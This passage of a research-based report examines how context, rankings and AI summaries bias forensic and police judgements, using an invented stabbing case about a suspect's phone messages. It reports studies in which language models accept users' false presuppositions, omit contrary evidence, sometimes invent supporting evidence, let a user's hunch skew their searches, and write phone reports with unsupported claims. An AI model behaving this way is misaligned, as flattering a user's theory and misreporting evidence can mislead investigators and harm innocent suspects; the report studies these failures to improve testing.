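Outside information can also make people more accurate. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025), 195 people recruited online watched short mock security camera videos of a man walking down a corridor. After each video, they saw a photograph and decided whether it showed the same man. Before some of the photographs, they read that a "super-recognizer", someone exceptionally good with faces, had said that the photograph did or did not match. The researchers made half of these statements correct.

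When the photograph showed a different man, a correct statement of "no match" raised the average score from 4.7 right answers out of six to 5.0. When it showed the same man, a wrong "no match" lowered the score from 4.9 to 4.5 and made people slower and less confident. Statements that the faces matched made no significant difference in either case, compared with no statement.

Blurrier video made people less accurate, but it did not significantly increase the influence of the statements. This does not quite fit the idea that outside information most affects judgments of ambiguous items, although even the better video was fairly poor. The participants were members of the public, and only one scored high enough on a standard test to count as a super-recognizer. They were also reacting to another person's verdict, which is more like a colleague's opinion or a machine's ranking than a confession.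 It was reasonable for them to give some weight to the verdict of a person who was supposed to be much better at the task.

Context can make examiners more accurate, but telling them everything causes a problem when somebody has to combine the evidence. Suppose a court starts with even odds that a man committed a burglary. He has confessed, and the confession is four times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. There is also a smudged fingerprint, which a careful examiner who knew nothing else would judge five times as likely if he is guilty. If the two are independent, the odds of guilt become 20 to one, a probability of about 95 per cent.

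Now suppose the examiner hears of the confession and lets it influence the comparison, so that the fingerprint seems 20 times as likely if the man is guilty as if he is innocent. A court that treats the fingerprint as separate evidence multiplies the odds by four again for the confession and arrives at 80 to one, or about 99 per cent. The examiner may well have named the right man, but the court has counted the confession twice, and if the confession is false, the fingerprint will seem to confirm it.

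### Which information does an examiner need?

The National Commission on Forensic Science, an American advisory body, held in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* that examiners should rely solely on information relevant to their task. It defined task-relevant information as what a competent examiner needs to draw a conclusion from the item itself by an accepted method. By this definition, a fingerprint examiner may need to know what surface a mark came from, because a curved surface can distort it, but does not need to know about a confession.

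Forensic analysts do not always agree on which information is relevant to their work. *What do Forensic Analysts Consider Relevant to their Decision Making?* (2019), from CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, summarises a survey of 183 analysts in four fields. They classified 16 kinds of information about a case, suspect or victim as essential, irrelevant or something they would review if available. Of the 64 combinations of field and information, analysts in the same field contradicted each other on 45 and agreed unanimously on three, although more than three quarters of them agreed on 36. Crime scene investigators disagreed most. They are more like detectives than the other analysts are, because their job is to gather information rather than analyse one item.

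Relevant information is harder to separate from irrelevant information in chat messages than in fingerprint comparisons. An examiner can compare ridges without knowing whose they are, but a message may mean very little without its context. In the invented stabbing case, Daniel wrote "I'll sort him out tonight." To understand this, a reader has to know who "him" is, whom Daniel was writing to, what they had just been discussing and when he sent it. These details are all relevant because they change what the message means. If the previous message asked when Daniel would repay a friend, he was probably talking about money. If he sent it an hour after the stabbing, he was not planning the attack.

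But the same fact can both explain a message and bias its reader. If Daniel quarrelled with the victim that morning, a detective has a good reason to think that "him" was the victim. Knowing about the quarrel also leads the detective to expect threats, even in messages that contain none. Sunde said in the interview that it is not straightforward to say what is irrelevant in a digital examination, and that it probably has to be decided case by case. She compared starting with too little context to walking into a library.

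A manager also cannot keep all the biasing context away from an examiner who has to read the phone. A laboratory can leave a confession off the form that accompanies a fingerprint, but an examiner reading Daniel's phone might open a message in which his sister asks, "What have you done?", and then read the next two hundred messages with that question in mind.

Some information is still easy to classify. An old shoplifting conviction or a colleague's dislike of Daniel doesn't help anyone interpret "sort him out". A confession is harder to classify, because the detective can reasonably use it to interpret the message as a threat against the victim. The detective should not then cite the message as independent support for the confession, because without the confession Daniel might have been talking about a debt.

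## What happens when a machine ranks the candidates first?

If police find a fingerprint at a crime scene and have no suspect, a computer usually picks and ranks the prints that an examiner will compare with it. These automated fingerprint identification systems, which companies developed in the late 1970s, are the best-studied example of machine preselection in police work. An examiner who opens the first print on the list may know nothing about the crime or the person, but does know that the software ranked it above perhaps millions of others.

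### How a fingerprint search works

*Toward better AFIS practice in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes the usual steps in a fingerprint search. The examiner first checks that the mark is clear enough to search. If police already suspect someone whose prints are on file, the examiner compares those prints with the mark by hand, and runs a search only if that comparison does not identify the suspect. The software, the examiner or both then mark the points where ridges end or split, and the software looks for stored prints with a similar arrangement of points. It scores the candidates and lists them in order of similarity. The examiner typically compares the top 10 to 20 with the mark and decides whether any of them came from the same finger.

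The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) reviewed how well these systems work. They are very accurate when police search with clean prints of all ten fingers, but marks from crime scenes are much harder to match. In a first official test in 2010, the best system searched 100,000 prints and ranked the right one first for only 66.7 per cent of 1,114 marks. Later versions did better. AAAS also stressed that companies built the software to find similar prints, not to decide whether two prints came from the same finger or how strong the evidence is. The software can return a full list of candidates even if the person who left the mark has never given fingerprints.

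The wrongful arrest of Brandon Mayfield after the Madrid bombings began with a computer search that listed 20 possible matches for a crime-scene fingerprint. Three FBI examiners and an independent one concluded that the print was his. According to the Justice Department's inspector general, Mayfield was fourth on the list, so the examiners did not simply accept the top candidate. After finding up to ten points of unusual similarity, they began to see further features in the crime-scene print that were only in Mayfield's.

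Searching a large database makes this kind of coincidence more likely. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* points out that as a database grows, the software is more likely to find the right person, but also more likely to find a stranger with a nearly identical print. Large collections of messages have a similar problem. Suppose one innocent message in 5,000 reads like a threat out of context. A phone with 1,000 messages will usually contain none of these, but Daniel's 60,000 messages will contain about 12. Software that ranks messages by how threatening they look will put those 12 near the top.

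### 23 examiners and 3,680 lists

Researchers have to change the order of the list to find out whether a print's place on it affects the examiner. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework, each with 15 prints, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, an earlier report on what appears to be the same experiment, explain that only some lists contained the matching print. The researchers put it first, last or close to one end.

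The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners missed it, either by excluding it or by calling the comparison inconclusive. The effect was stronger when they spent less time on the comparison. Examiners also sometimes matched the mark to the wrong person's print, even when the right print was further down the list, and these errors were more likely at the top. The similarity score of the matching print made no difference.

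The fingerprint examiners also spent more time on whichever print was at the top, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), which reports a similar, later experiment with faces. Spending less time on the lower prints could explain the missed matches (omission errors) but not the false matches (commission errors), because the examiners looked longest at the prints they falsely matched. Perhaps they expected the top print to match, and so needed less similarity to declare a match.

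In ordinary work, examiners have good reason to expect the match at the top of the list. Gibb and Riemen describe a system that places 95 per cent of its hits there. With a list of 15 prints, an examiner who looks only at the first does a fifteenth of the work and still finds 95 of every 100 matches the software found. Dror and colleagues changed the order, so a habit that usually saves time began to cause mistakes. Their experiment is good evidence that examiners rely on rank, but it doesn't measure how often this leads to errors when the software's own order is intact. It also had only 23 participants, however many comparisons they made.

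Even when the system is accurate, an examiner who treats the rank as a reason to declare a match is counting the same evidence twice, because the software ranked the print first based on the same ridges the examiner is comparing. A court similarly double-counts when it hears both a confession and a fingerprint comparison that was influenced by the confession.

Missed matches are also harder to catch than false ones. In many laboratories a second examiner checks the matches the first one declares, but a print the first examiner skipped may not be checked again. Misses are also more common. Gibb and Riemen cite a large FBI study in which examiners had a false-negative rate of 7.5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The Dutch national police send a mark with no hit to further examiners, who mark it up again and repeat the search. The force was also considering whether to hide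 the scores and shuffle the candidate list.

### Random scores on faces

Facial recognition software similarly compares an image, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns possible matches, often with a confidence score. Stewart and Kukucka tested whether the score affects how people judge the faces. They recruited 149 American adults online and showed them a real security camera image of a suspect, along with three photographs that facial recognition software had supposedly selected. The photographs showed similar-looking men whom the researchers had found on the internet, all presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned the photographs scores of 98, 90 and 84.

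Participants rated how similar each man looked to the suspect, from 1 to 7, then chose one as the criminal or answered "none of them". A second task used different faces and replaced the score with a short piece of information about each man. One had convictions for similar crimes, one was already in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. The researchers again assigned these details at random.

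| Detail shown with the face | Average similarity rating | Share of those who chose a face |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces looked, but not whom people identified. This could happen if a score raised a face's rating without changing which face was rated highest. Someone who rates the three faces 6, 3 and 2 might raise the second to 4 because of its high score and still choose the first. The experiment may also have missed a modest effect on identifications, because only 110 people chose a face in this task, so each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points.

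The difference between ratings and identifications matters because an investigation involves many judgements before anyone names a suspect. An officer might decide that a man's face is similar enough to justify requesting his phone records, or write "strong resemblance" in a report that a colleague later reads. A random score could influence either step even if the officer would never have identified the man as the criminal. Researchers would miss this influence if they recorded only the final choice, though recording only impressions might lead them to exaggerate how much the machine changes what people do.

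The criminal record had the opposite effect. It raised the similarity rating only slightly, but the man who had one received about half of all identifications. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may bias people more than a number does. If so, AI summaries would be a concern because they are written in prose. But the task with scores used only white faces, the task with stories used only Black faces, and most participants were white. People find it harder to recognise faces of another race, and outside information may have more influence on harder judgements. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the difference came from the stories or from the race of the faces.

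Most participants also seem to have paid little attention to the details. They had to say which of six statements about the men were true, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. Some may have noticed that a man had been in prison without realising that this gave him an alibi. A detective would probably read more carefully. The participants' lack of training was fairly realistic, though. Only 5 per cent of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it, according to an official American report cited by Stewart and Kukucka.

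### When people rely on the machine more

Research outside policing suggests that automation bias gets worse when the machine's answer is hard to check. In 2017, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care. They found the bias even in people with a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the answer was complicated to verify. Many researchers had believed that it occurred only when people had to do several things at once.

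By this measure, statements in the same AI summary can differ greatly. If a summary quotes a message from Daniel and links to it, the detective can check the quotation in seconds. If it contains the sentence "There is no evidence that Daniel was elsewhere", the detective may have to search all 60,000 messages. A keyword search for the name of the other town won't find a message that refers only to "the away pitch".

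In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners relied on it too much, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented this. Reliable machines can make the problem worse, because someone who has checked a hundred correct answers has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Police forces will rightly want the most accurate tool they can get, but detectives may check its output less carefully as a result.

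Accountability can reduce automation errors, depending on what people are accountable for. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested volunteers on a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Accountability for other parts of the job did not have the same benefit. A detective whose supervisor asks mainly how many phones still need to be examined may therefore check the AI's output less than one who has to explain in court why a message went unread.

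Small amounts of extra work can also discourage checking. In a 2025 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Requiring people to correct the errors they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Paying for good performance made no consistent difference, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. If officers have to fill in a form each time the software selects the wrong message, the force may receive fewer reports of mistakes and believe that the software has improved.

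Most of this evidence comes from pilots, clinicians, students and online workers, whose tasks usually had a right answer. It is probably more useful for identifying what reduces detectives' checking than for estimating how often they would miss something.

### Advice that fits what officers already think

Police officers do not accept everything a machine recommends. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers on descriptions of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, officers had to choose between two places to intercept the fleeing offender, and a mock AI system recommended one. The researchers had interviewed other officers to learn which place experience would favour. These officers expected cash machine robbers, for example, to escape by motorway in a fast car.

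Officers trusted the recommendation more when it fitted this professional judgement. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust was about 5.3 when it did and between 4.7 and 5.0 when it did not. They were also more likely to follow advice they trusted more. Explaining the recommendation made no significant difference. But in an experiment on predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) found that explanations combining text and images increased retired officers' trust in the AI without improving their decisions.

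Selten and colleagues conclude that officers doing this kind of work are more prone to confirmation bias than to automation bias. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Officers still rated their trust in the unexpected advice above the middle of the scale, and it is reasonable to trust advice more when it agrees with one's own experience. The analysis also left out a group of officers who had received no advice, so it is impossible to tell how many officers followed the machine and how many would have gone to the same place anyway.

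Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found a more troubling kind of selectivity in an earlier set of Dutch experiments. Participants judged teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They did not follow an algorithm more than a human expert. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. The scandal may have made officials more careful.

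These results can be compatible with the fingerprint-list results. An examiner has no opinion about 15 strangers' prints before the list arrives, so the examiner's first expectation comes from the software's ranking. The Dutch officers already had an expectation and could compare the advice with it. A detective may be in either position, depending on whether there is already a suspect when the AI output arrives. Experts can also rely on AI too little, as radiologists do when they give a correct AI reading too little weight.

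### From a ranked list to a summary

Like the fingerprint examiner, a detective with a ranked list of 40 messages will probably spend more time on the top ones. If most of those are useful, the detective may stop reading before the end of the list. Anyone who reviews the work later is likely to start with the messages in the case file, just as the second fingerprint examiner starts with the declared match.

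But a fingerprint examiner can see the other candidates. Each comes with an image of the ridges to compare with the mark, and the examiner can tell from the scores when the first two are nearly tied. An AI summary may give only one interpretation. If it includes the sentence "Daniel threatened the victim on the afternoon of the stabbing", the detective cannot see that the software might almost as easily have produced a sentence about a debt.

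Only one person left the mark, so an examiner who finds a better match further down a fingerprint list also has a reason to reject the first candidate. Finding one message doesn't rule out another in this way. The apparent threat and the football message can both be genuine, and the detective has to work out how they fit together. A good summary could help by putting them side by side, which a list ordered by relevance to the stabbing might never do.

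The effect of position is also harder to test in prose than in a list. Dror and colleagues could move a print from the top of a list to the bottom without changing the print. Moving a sentence in a summary may change what "he" or "afterwards" refers to, so a difference in readers' judgements could come from the new meaning instead of the new position. Researchers can avoid some of this by writing sentences that make sense in any order, but the result will look less like the summaries that detectives receive.

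## How does an AI summary select and reword a person's messages?

Software summarises the messages on a phone by finding those that seem to answer the detective's question, deciding which of them are relevant, then shortening and rewording them. Makers publish few details of how their tools do this, and some tools merge or repeat these steps. A detective's theory that a suspect is guilty can affect the result at each step, starting with the question.

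### The detective's question

In the invented stabbing case, the detective could ask for "all Daniel's contact with the victim", "messages in which Daniel threatens the victim" or "the evidence that Daniel planned the attack". Even software that followed these requests perfectly would leave out the message about football that gives Daniel an alibi, because it isn't contact with the victim, a threat or evidence of a plan. To find it, the detective would have to ask where Daniel was that evening.

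The third request also assumes that Daniel planned the attack, and language models often don't challenge such assumptions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) worded each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence. They tested models that work through intermediate steps before answering, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the model, 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims went unchallenged, rising to 37 to 70 per cent when the wording was most insistent.

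The researchers also read 240 answers in which two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, had supported a false claim. In 43 per cent of them, the model had picked out supporting information, omitted contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12 per cent contained invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a piece of writing in support of the claim. Such a request is partly an instruction to be one-sided, so in some of these wrong answers the model was doing what the user asked. But "summarise the evidence that Daniel planned the attack" is the same kind of request. However, the models in this test answered from what they had learned in training, whereas a phone tool is given the messages. The tests date from December 2025, and there are newer models now.

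Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with its user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists forms that are harder to notice than telling the user "you're right", including leaving out a relevant concern and matching the user's apparent certainty. If the detective writes "we know Daniel did this", the summary may omit qualifiers such as "possibly".

The detective cannot solve this just by keeping quiet about the theory. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often shift towards a claim in the prompt whether or not it is presented as the user's belief. They shift further when the claim seems well supported. When a supposedly reliable source contradicts the user, they more often side with the source. A line of case background such as "intelligence suggests that Daniel held a grudge" could therefore influence the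 summary more than the detective's own opinion would, though it should have some influence if the intelligence is good.

Leaving out background on the investigation can also make the results worse. In *Scout* (Murtuza, 2025), which describes a prototype for sorting seized files, extra context about the investigation often improved them. For a test on emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, Murtuza included background on the investigation in the prompt. A laboratory faces a similar choice when it decides what to tell a fingerprint examiner, but here the case theory can go into the same prompt as the instructions.

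*SWAY* (2026) suggests measuring the influence of a user's belief by asking whether the model would still agree if the belief were the opposite. A tester could repeatedly give a tool the same phone data and the same neutral request, adding "I think Daniel did it" to half the runs and "I think Daniel is innocent" to the other half. Only the stated belief differs, so if the tool consistently selects different messages in the two halves, that belief is the reason.

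### Finding the messages

At ten words each, Daniel's 60,000 messages are about as long as *War and Peace*. Some models can process that much text at once, but this is slow and expensive, so a tool may search the messages first or split them into blocks.

Software can search messages by words or by meaning. To search by meaning, it converts the question and every message into long lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts mean similar things, and retrieves the messages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A question about threats is therefore more likely to retrieve "I'll sort him out tonight" than "Who's bringing the bibs?", even if Daniel's reply to the second message puts him in another town. Exculpatory messages may often be hard to find this way, because an alibi usually shows someone doing something ordinary.

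Newer tools can let the model write its own searches, choose which results to open and decide when to stop. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether a user's wrong hunch affects this process. They invented small collections of documents, most about as long as a text message, and asked ten models questions such as who had written a set of tables. Some documents supported the right name and others a wrong one. In half the trials they compared, the user suggested the wrong name, said they were unsure and asked the model to check.

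The table shows how many percentage points the hunch took off the share of trials in which the model's searches returned any evidence against the hunch, the share in which the model opened such evidence, and the share of correct answers.

| Model | Found contrary evidence | Opened it | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −55.5 | −55.0 | −43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −41.0 | −42.5 | −42.0 |
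| Qwen3-Next | −9.5 | −32.5 | −34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | −21.5 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | −1.5 | −21.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | no detected effect | no detected effect | no detected effect |

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but often did not open it, while MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku mostly opened it and still gave more wrong answers. Missing responses made the results for the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, unusable. Because the models failed in different ways, a police force cannot assume that one tool is safe because another passed a test, and it needs to know when the maker replaces a tool's underlying model.

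The searches may have failed because the tool matched keywords, rather than because of the model's tendency to agree with the user. A search for the name the user had suggested returned documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu could not separate this effect from a preference for supporting evidence. The distinction makes little difference to the detective, since a search for "Daniel" and "knife" will return messages about Daniel and knives whatever the reason for the search.

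The order of the results also mattered. When Xiao and Yu put the document with the wrong answer first instead of the right one, nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 points. But when the models received all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of them. The searching models could take only three actions, so they had less chance to read everything, and a model allowed more actions might do better. Still, a ranking can evidently affect the model that writes a summary as well as the person who reads it.

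Earlier searches can also affect how a model handles later ones. Xiao and Yu tested nine models, each with a history of ten unproductive searches and again with a history of ten neutral ones. After the unproductive searches, eight were less likely to switch to a more productive line, most of them by 4 to 17 points and Qwen3-Next by 63.5. A detective who has spent an hour asking about Daniel might get better results by opening a new session before asking about the business partner.

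When the researchers told the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, Qwen3-Next became 23 points more accurate and GLM-5 about 30. MiniMax opened contrary documents more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

Splitting the history into blocks avoids the problem of choosing search terms, because the model processes every block. But a cut can separate a reply such as "yeah, I'll be there" from the question that gives it meaning. The tool also has to combine the block summaries into one, so a message must be selected at least twice to reach the detective. If each round kept it 80 per cent of the time, it would get through two rounds only 64 per cent of the time.

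### Deciding what is relevant

Once the software has a set of candidates, the model labels each one relevant or irrelevant, or scores it. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026) had GPT-4 extract items such as names, searches and messages from a phone's databases and rate its confidence in each from 1 to 10. The tool dropped everything below 5. The researchers meant this to keep out speculation, but acknowledged that it could also remove valid items that lacked context.

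A message with little context may be the one an investigator should look into. "See you at the away pitch" might get a low score because the model cannot determine where the pitch is or whether Daniel went. "I'll sort him out tonight" is just as ambiguous but could get a high score because it looks clear. Such a confidence score would favour messages that seem to make sense on their own, as threats often do.

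Slang, code and jokes can cause a summary to leave out incriminating messages or present innocent ones as incriminating. *The AI Blind Spot* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields that does not test any tool, cites a recent American indictment in which prosecutors treated "surgery" and "flights" as code for the dates of business deals. A model might classify the messages about surgery as health-related, whereas a human reader might question why they mention so many operations. A model might also take a joke literally, as when Daniel writes "I'm going to kill him" about a teammate who has missed a penalty, especially if it has been told that Daniel is a suspect in a stabbing.

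### Making it shorter

The model then has to fit what remains into a page or two. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured whether summaries give too much space to the start of a text. They had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, divided each original into thirds, and calculated how similar the summary was to each third. In 5.94 per cent of cases, the summary was closer to the first third than to the middle third by more than a set margin.

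Some of that emphasis may have been right, since interviewers often introduce the main subject first. But favouring the opening of a chat can mislead. If Daniel and the victim quarrel at three o'clock and make up at six, such a summary will mention the quarrel and may leave out the apology. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, two Llama 3 models and Phi-3-mini, all small or old by now, and the texts were far shorter than a phone's message history. The 6 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often a current police tool would do this.

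As one remedy, Alessa and colleagues tried summarising the beginning, middle and end separately, giving each about the same space. A tool that summarises phone messages could give every day the same space, but the evening of the stabbing probably deserves more than an ordinary day, and deciding how much more requires a judgement about the case.

Developers can also tell the model to be fair to both sides. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes an instruction warning the model that its documents may favor one side and telling it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side equally. The instruction does not change which documents the model receives, so the paper combines it with a separate step that balances them. If the search misses the football message, the summary will omit it even if the model treats the other messages fairly. Giving both sides equal weight can also mislead when the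 evidence strongly favors one side, as it will on the phones of many guilty people.

### Choosing the words

A summary can include the right messages and still change their tone. Alessa and colleagues found that the sentiment of the summary (positive, negative or neutral) differed from that of the original in 21.86 per cent of cases. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the sentiment labels, so some of these differences may be labelling errors.

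In the news interviews, which are closer to police material than product reviews are, the models did not generally make the text more negative. Between 9 and 13 per cent of summaries went from negative to neutral, depending on the model, and 7 to 9 per cent went from neutral to negative. Fewer than 1 per cent switched between positive and negative. Toning down a text does not always help the suspect. If the victim had threatened Daniel and the summary called this a disagreement, Daniel could lose initial support for a self-defence argument.

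Sentiment is a crude measure, because a sentence can be neutral in tone and still push the reader towards one interpretation. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, looked for this kind of framing in 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 models wrote of BBC News articles. In one example, the human summary was that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. The model's version began "South Africa has been hit by a growing scandal". Both are compatible with the facts, but the word "scandal" adds a judgement about them.

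Larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, often framed their summaries more than the human writers did. The human writers framed about 53 per cent of their summaries of political news and 31 per cent of those on health and science. Three GPT models labelled the summaries as framed or unframed. Experts who checked a sample of 320 agreed with 78 per cent of the "framed" labels and found framing in 16 per cent of the summaries labelled unframed, and Pastorino and Moosavi adjusted their estimates accordingly. The study covers older models and measures how often framing occurs, but not whom it favours. It is not evidence that models lean towards guilt when they summarise messages, but the amount of framing it found is a good reason to check whether they do.

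For Daniel, a single verb might make the difference. "Daniel told a friend he would sort someone out" stays close to the message, while "Daniel threatened the victim" presents one interpretation of "someone" and "sort out" as fact. "Daniel claimed to be at football" sounds more doubtful than "Daniel wrote that he was at football". An officer who checks the summary sentence by sentence may accept all four, since each is based on a real message.

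### Tests on phones and police reports

For *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (July 2026), Das, Ahmed and colleagues gave three models data from two Android phones and told them to write reports using only that evidence. All three models found the 27 facts that the researchers had decided a report on the first phone, which came from a public dataset, should contain. The researchers then broke the reports on both phones into 612 claims, of which 595 were substantive enough to check. Of those, 163 (27 per cent) went beyond what the evidence supported, and four contradicted it.

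The models differed most in their references, which a detective would use to find the original message. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a valid reference for 89 per cent of the claims that needed one, and Qwen3 for 77 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, included every fact on the researchers' list in its report but gave no valid references, so a reader could not have traced any of those facts to a message.

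The researchers had decided in advance that the second phone contained nothing to report, but the models still produced 65 claims about it, 38 of which the evidence did not support. The researchers designed this as a stress test, and a real phone would seldom be so empty. Still, it resembles an important situation in policing, where a detective asks for findings from the phone of someone who had nothing to do with the crime. Each model wrote only one report per phone, so the test cannot show how much results vary between runs.

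Police reports are less like chat messages, but they also mix facts for and against a suspect. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) had GPT-3.5-turbo write over 140,000 legal memos from 20 real reports of shoplifting and drug offences. They varied the suspect's name and race, added legal flaws to some versions, and presented the user as either a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. With each memo, the model gave a score on a 100-point scale, where anything above 50 favoured bringing charges. They found no meaningful effect of race. The average score was above 50 for almost every combination of conditions, and only severe flaws lowered it much. With the more detailed prompt and an unaltered report, the score was 6.6 points higher for a prosecutor than for a defence lawyer.

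Some memos gave facts little weight even when they included them. One, written for a defence lawyer, noted that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine but still predicted that the prosecution would probably go ahead. Another, about alleged shoplifting, took no account of the police report's mention of the defendants "paying for the items".

The model was already old when the study appeared, and the study's design may explain part of the tilt towards guilt. The researchers asked the model, on behalf of the defence lawyer, what the prosecutor was likely to do, so a high score could be a realistic forecast. They also used only police reports that ended in an arrest. A phone contains messages from the suspect and friends, which may lean less towards guilt than police reports do.

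### Two tools with the same recall

A tool's recall is hard to measure. Khatiwala and colleagues reported 100 per cent recall for GPT-4, but calculated it by assuming that the model had missed nothing. Murtuza withheld accuracy figures for Scout because Scout's output varied between runs, and warned that investigators must still examine the files it does not flag. Das and colleagues checked recall against a list of facts, but gave only one figure for each model and no separate figure for facts that might favour a suspect.

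A single recall figure isn't enough to judge a tool, as an invented example shows. A phone holds 40,000 messages, of which 40 are incriminating and 20 exculpatory. Tool A flags 200 messages, including 36 of the incriminating ones and 10 of the exculpatory ones. It has found 46 of the 60 that matter, so its recall is 77 per cent. Tool B also flags 200 messages and has the same recall, but it finds a different set of 46.

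| | On the phone | Flagged by tool A | Flagged by tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| Exculpatory | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Irrelevant | 39,940 | 154 | 154 |
| Overall recall | | 77% | 77% |
| Incriminating to exculpatory | 2 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

The two tools would score the same on a test that reported only overall recall and the share of flagged messages that were relevant. But a detective who uses tool A sees 3.6 incriminating messages for every exculpatory one, while the actual ratio on the phone is two to one. Of the 39,800 messages that tool A leaves unflagged, 14 matter, and 10 of those are exculpatory. Even if the detective reads every flagged message correctly, they may become more convinced of the suspect's guilt than the phone's contents justify.

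The ratio measures the harm only roughly, because some messages matter more than others. One time-stamped photograph from another town could outweigh all 36 incriminating messages. If that photograph is among the 10 messages that tool A found, the 10 it missed may hardly matter, but if the tool missed the photograph, a good ratio for the rest would do little to reduce the harm.

A test would have to report recall separately for each kind of message to reveal the imbalance. For tool A, that is 90 per cent for incriminating messages and 50 per cent for exculpatory ones. To find what the tool missed, the testers would need to label every message on a test phone or plant messages whose meaning they already know. They should also repeat the test with neutral and leading questions, and report recall for both the flagged list and the finished summary, since the summary can omit flagged messages.

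One phone would not be enough to estimate recall precisely. Even if the 20 exculpatory messages were independent of each other, finding 10 of them would be compatible with a true recall from about 27 to 73 per cent. Messages from the same conversation tend to be found or missed together, which makes the estimate even less certain.

The testers would also have to agree on the labels. Das and colleagues' reviewers initially disagreed on 118 of 612 claims, even though they only had to decide whether the evidence supported a statement. Whether a message is exculpatory can depend on a defence that nobody has raised yet. A labeller who does not know when the stabbing happened would mark the football message as irrelevant.

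## Can an early AI summary anchor a theory about a suspect?

A detective without a suspect may find one in an AI summary. Suppose no witness in the invented stabbing case has named Daniel. The police have only the victim's phone, and the detective asks for a summary of everyone who had fallen out with the victim. The summary lists Daniel first because he and the victim argued about money in dozens of angry messages. The business partner comes sixth, although that quarrel was at least as bad, because it took place face to face and the phone contains only two curt messages about a meeting.

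The detective seizes Daniel's phone and asks the AI for messages that show hostility towards the victim. The second summary includes "I'll sort him out tonight." The detective then asks about knives and anything Daniel wrote while near the bar, and each summary contains something relevant. After four summaries, the case against Daniel looks much stronger than it did after one, but nobody has asked about the business partner.

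Every summary in this loop could be accurate, but the later ones might have looked much the same if Daniel were innocent. At the earlier rate, one innocent message in 5,000 reads like a threat, so the chance that a phone with 60,000 messages contains none is less than one in 100,000. Software asked to find threatening messages will therefore almost always find some, whoever owns the phone. Finding a few is hardly evidence against Daniel, but their content may be, since few innocent people write a message that names both the victim and the bar.

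The detective could find this out by making the same requests about the business partner's phone. But the police need a reason to seize a phone, and the first summary gave them a much better reason to seize Daniel's.

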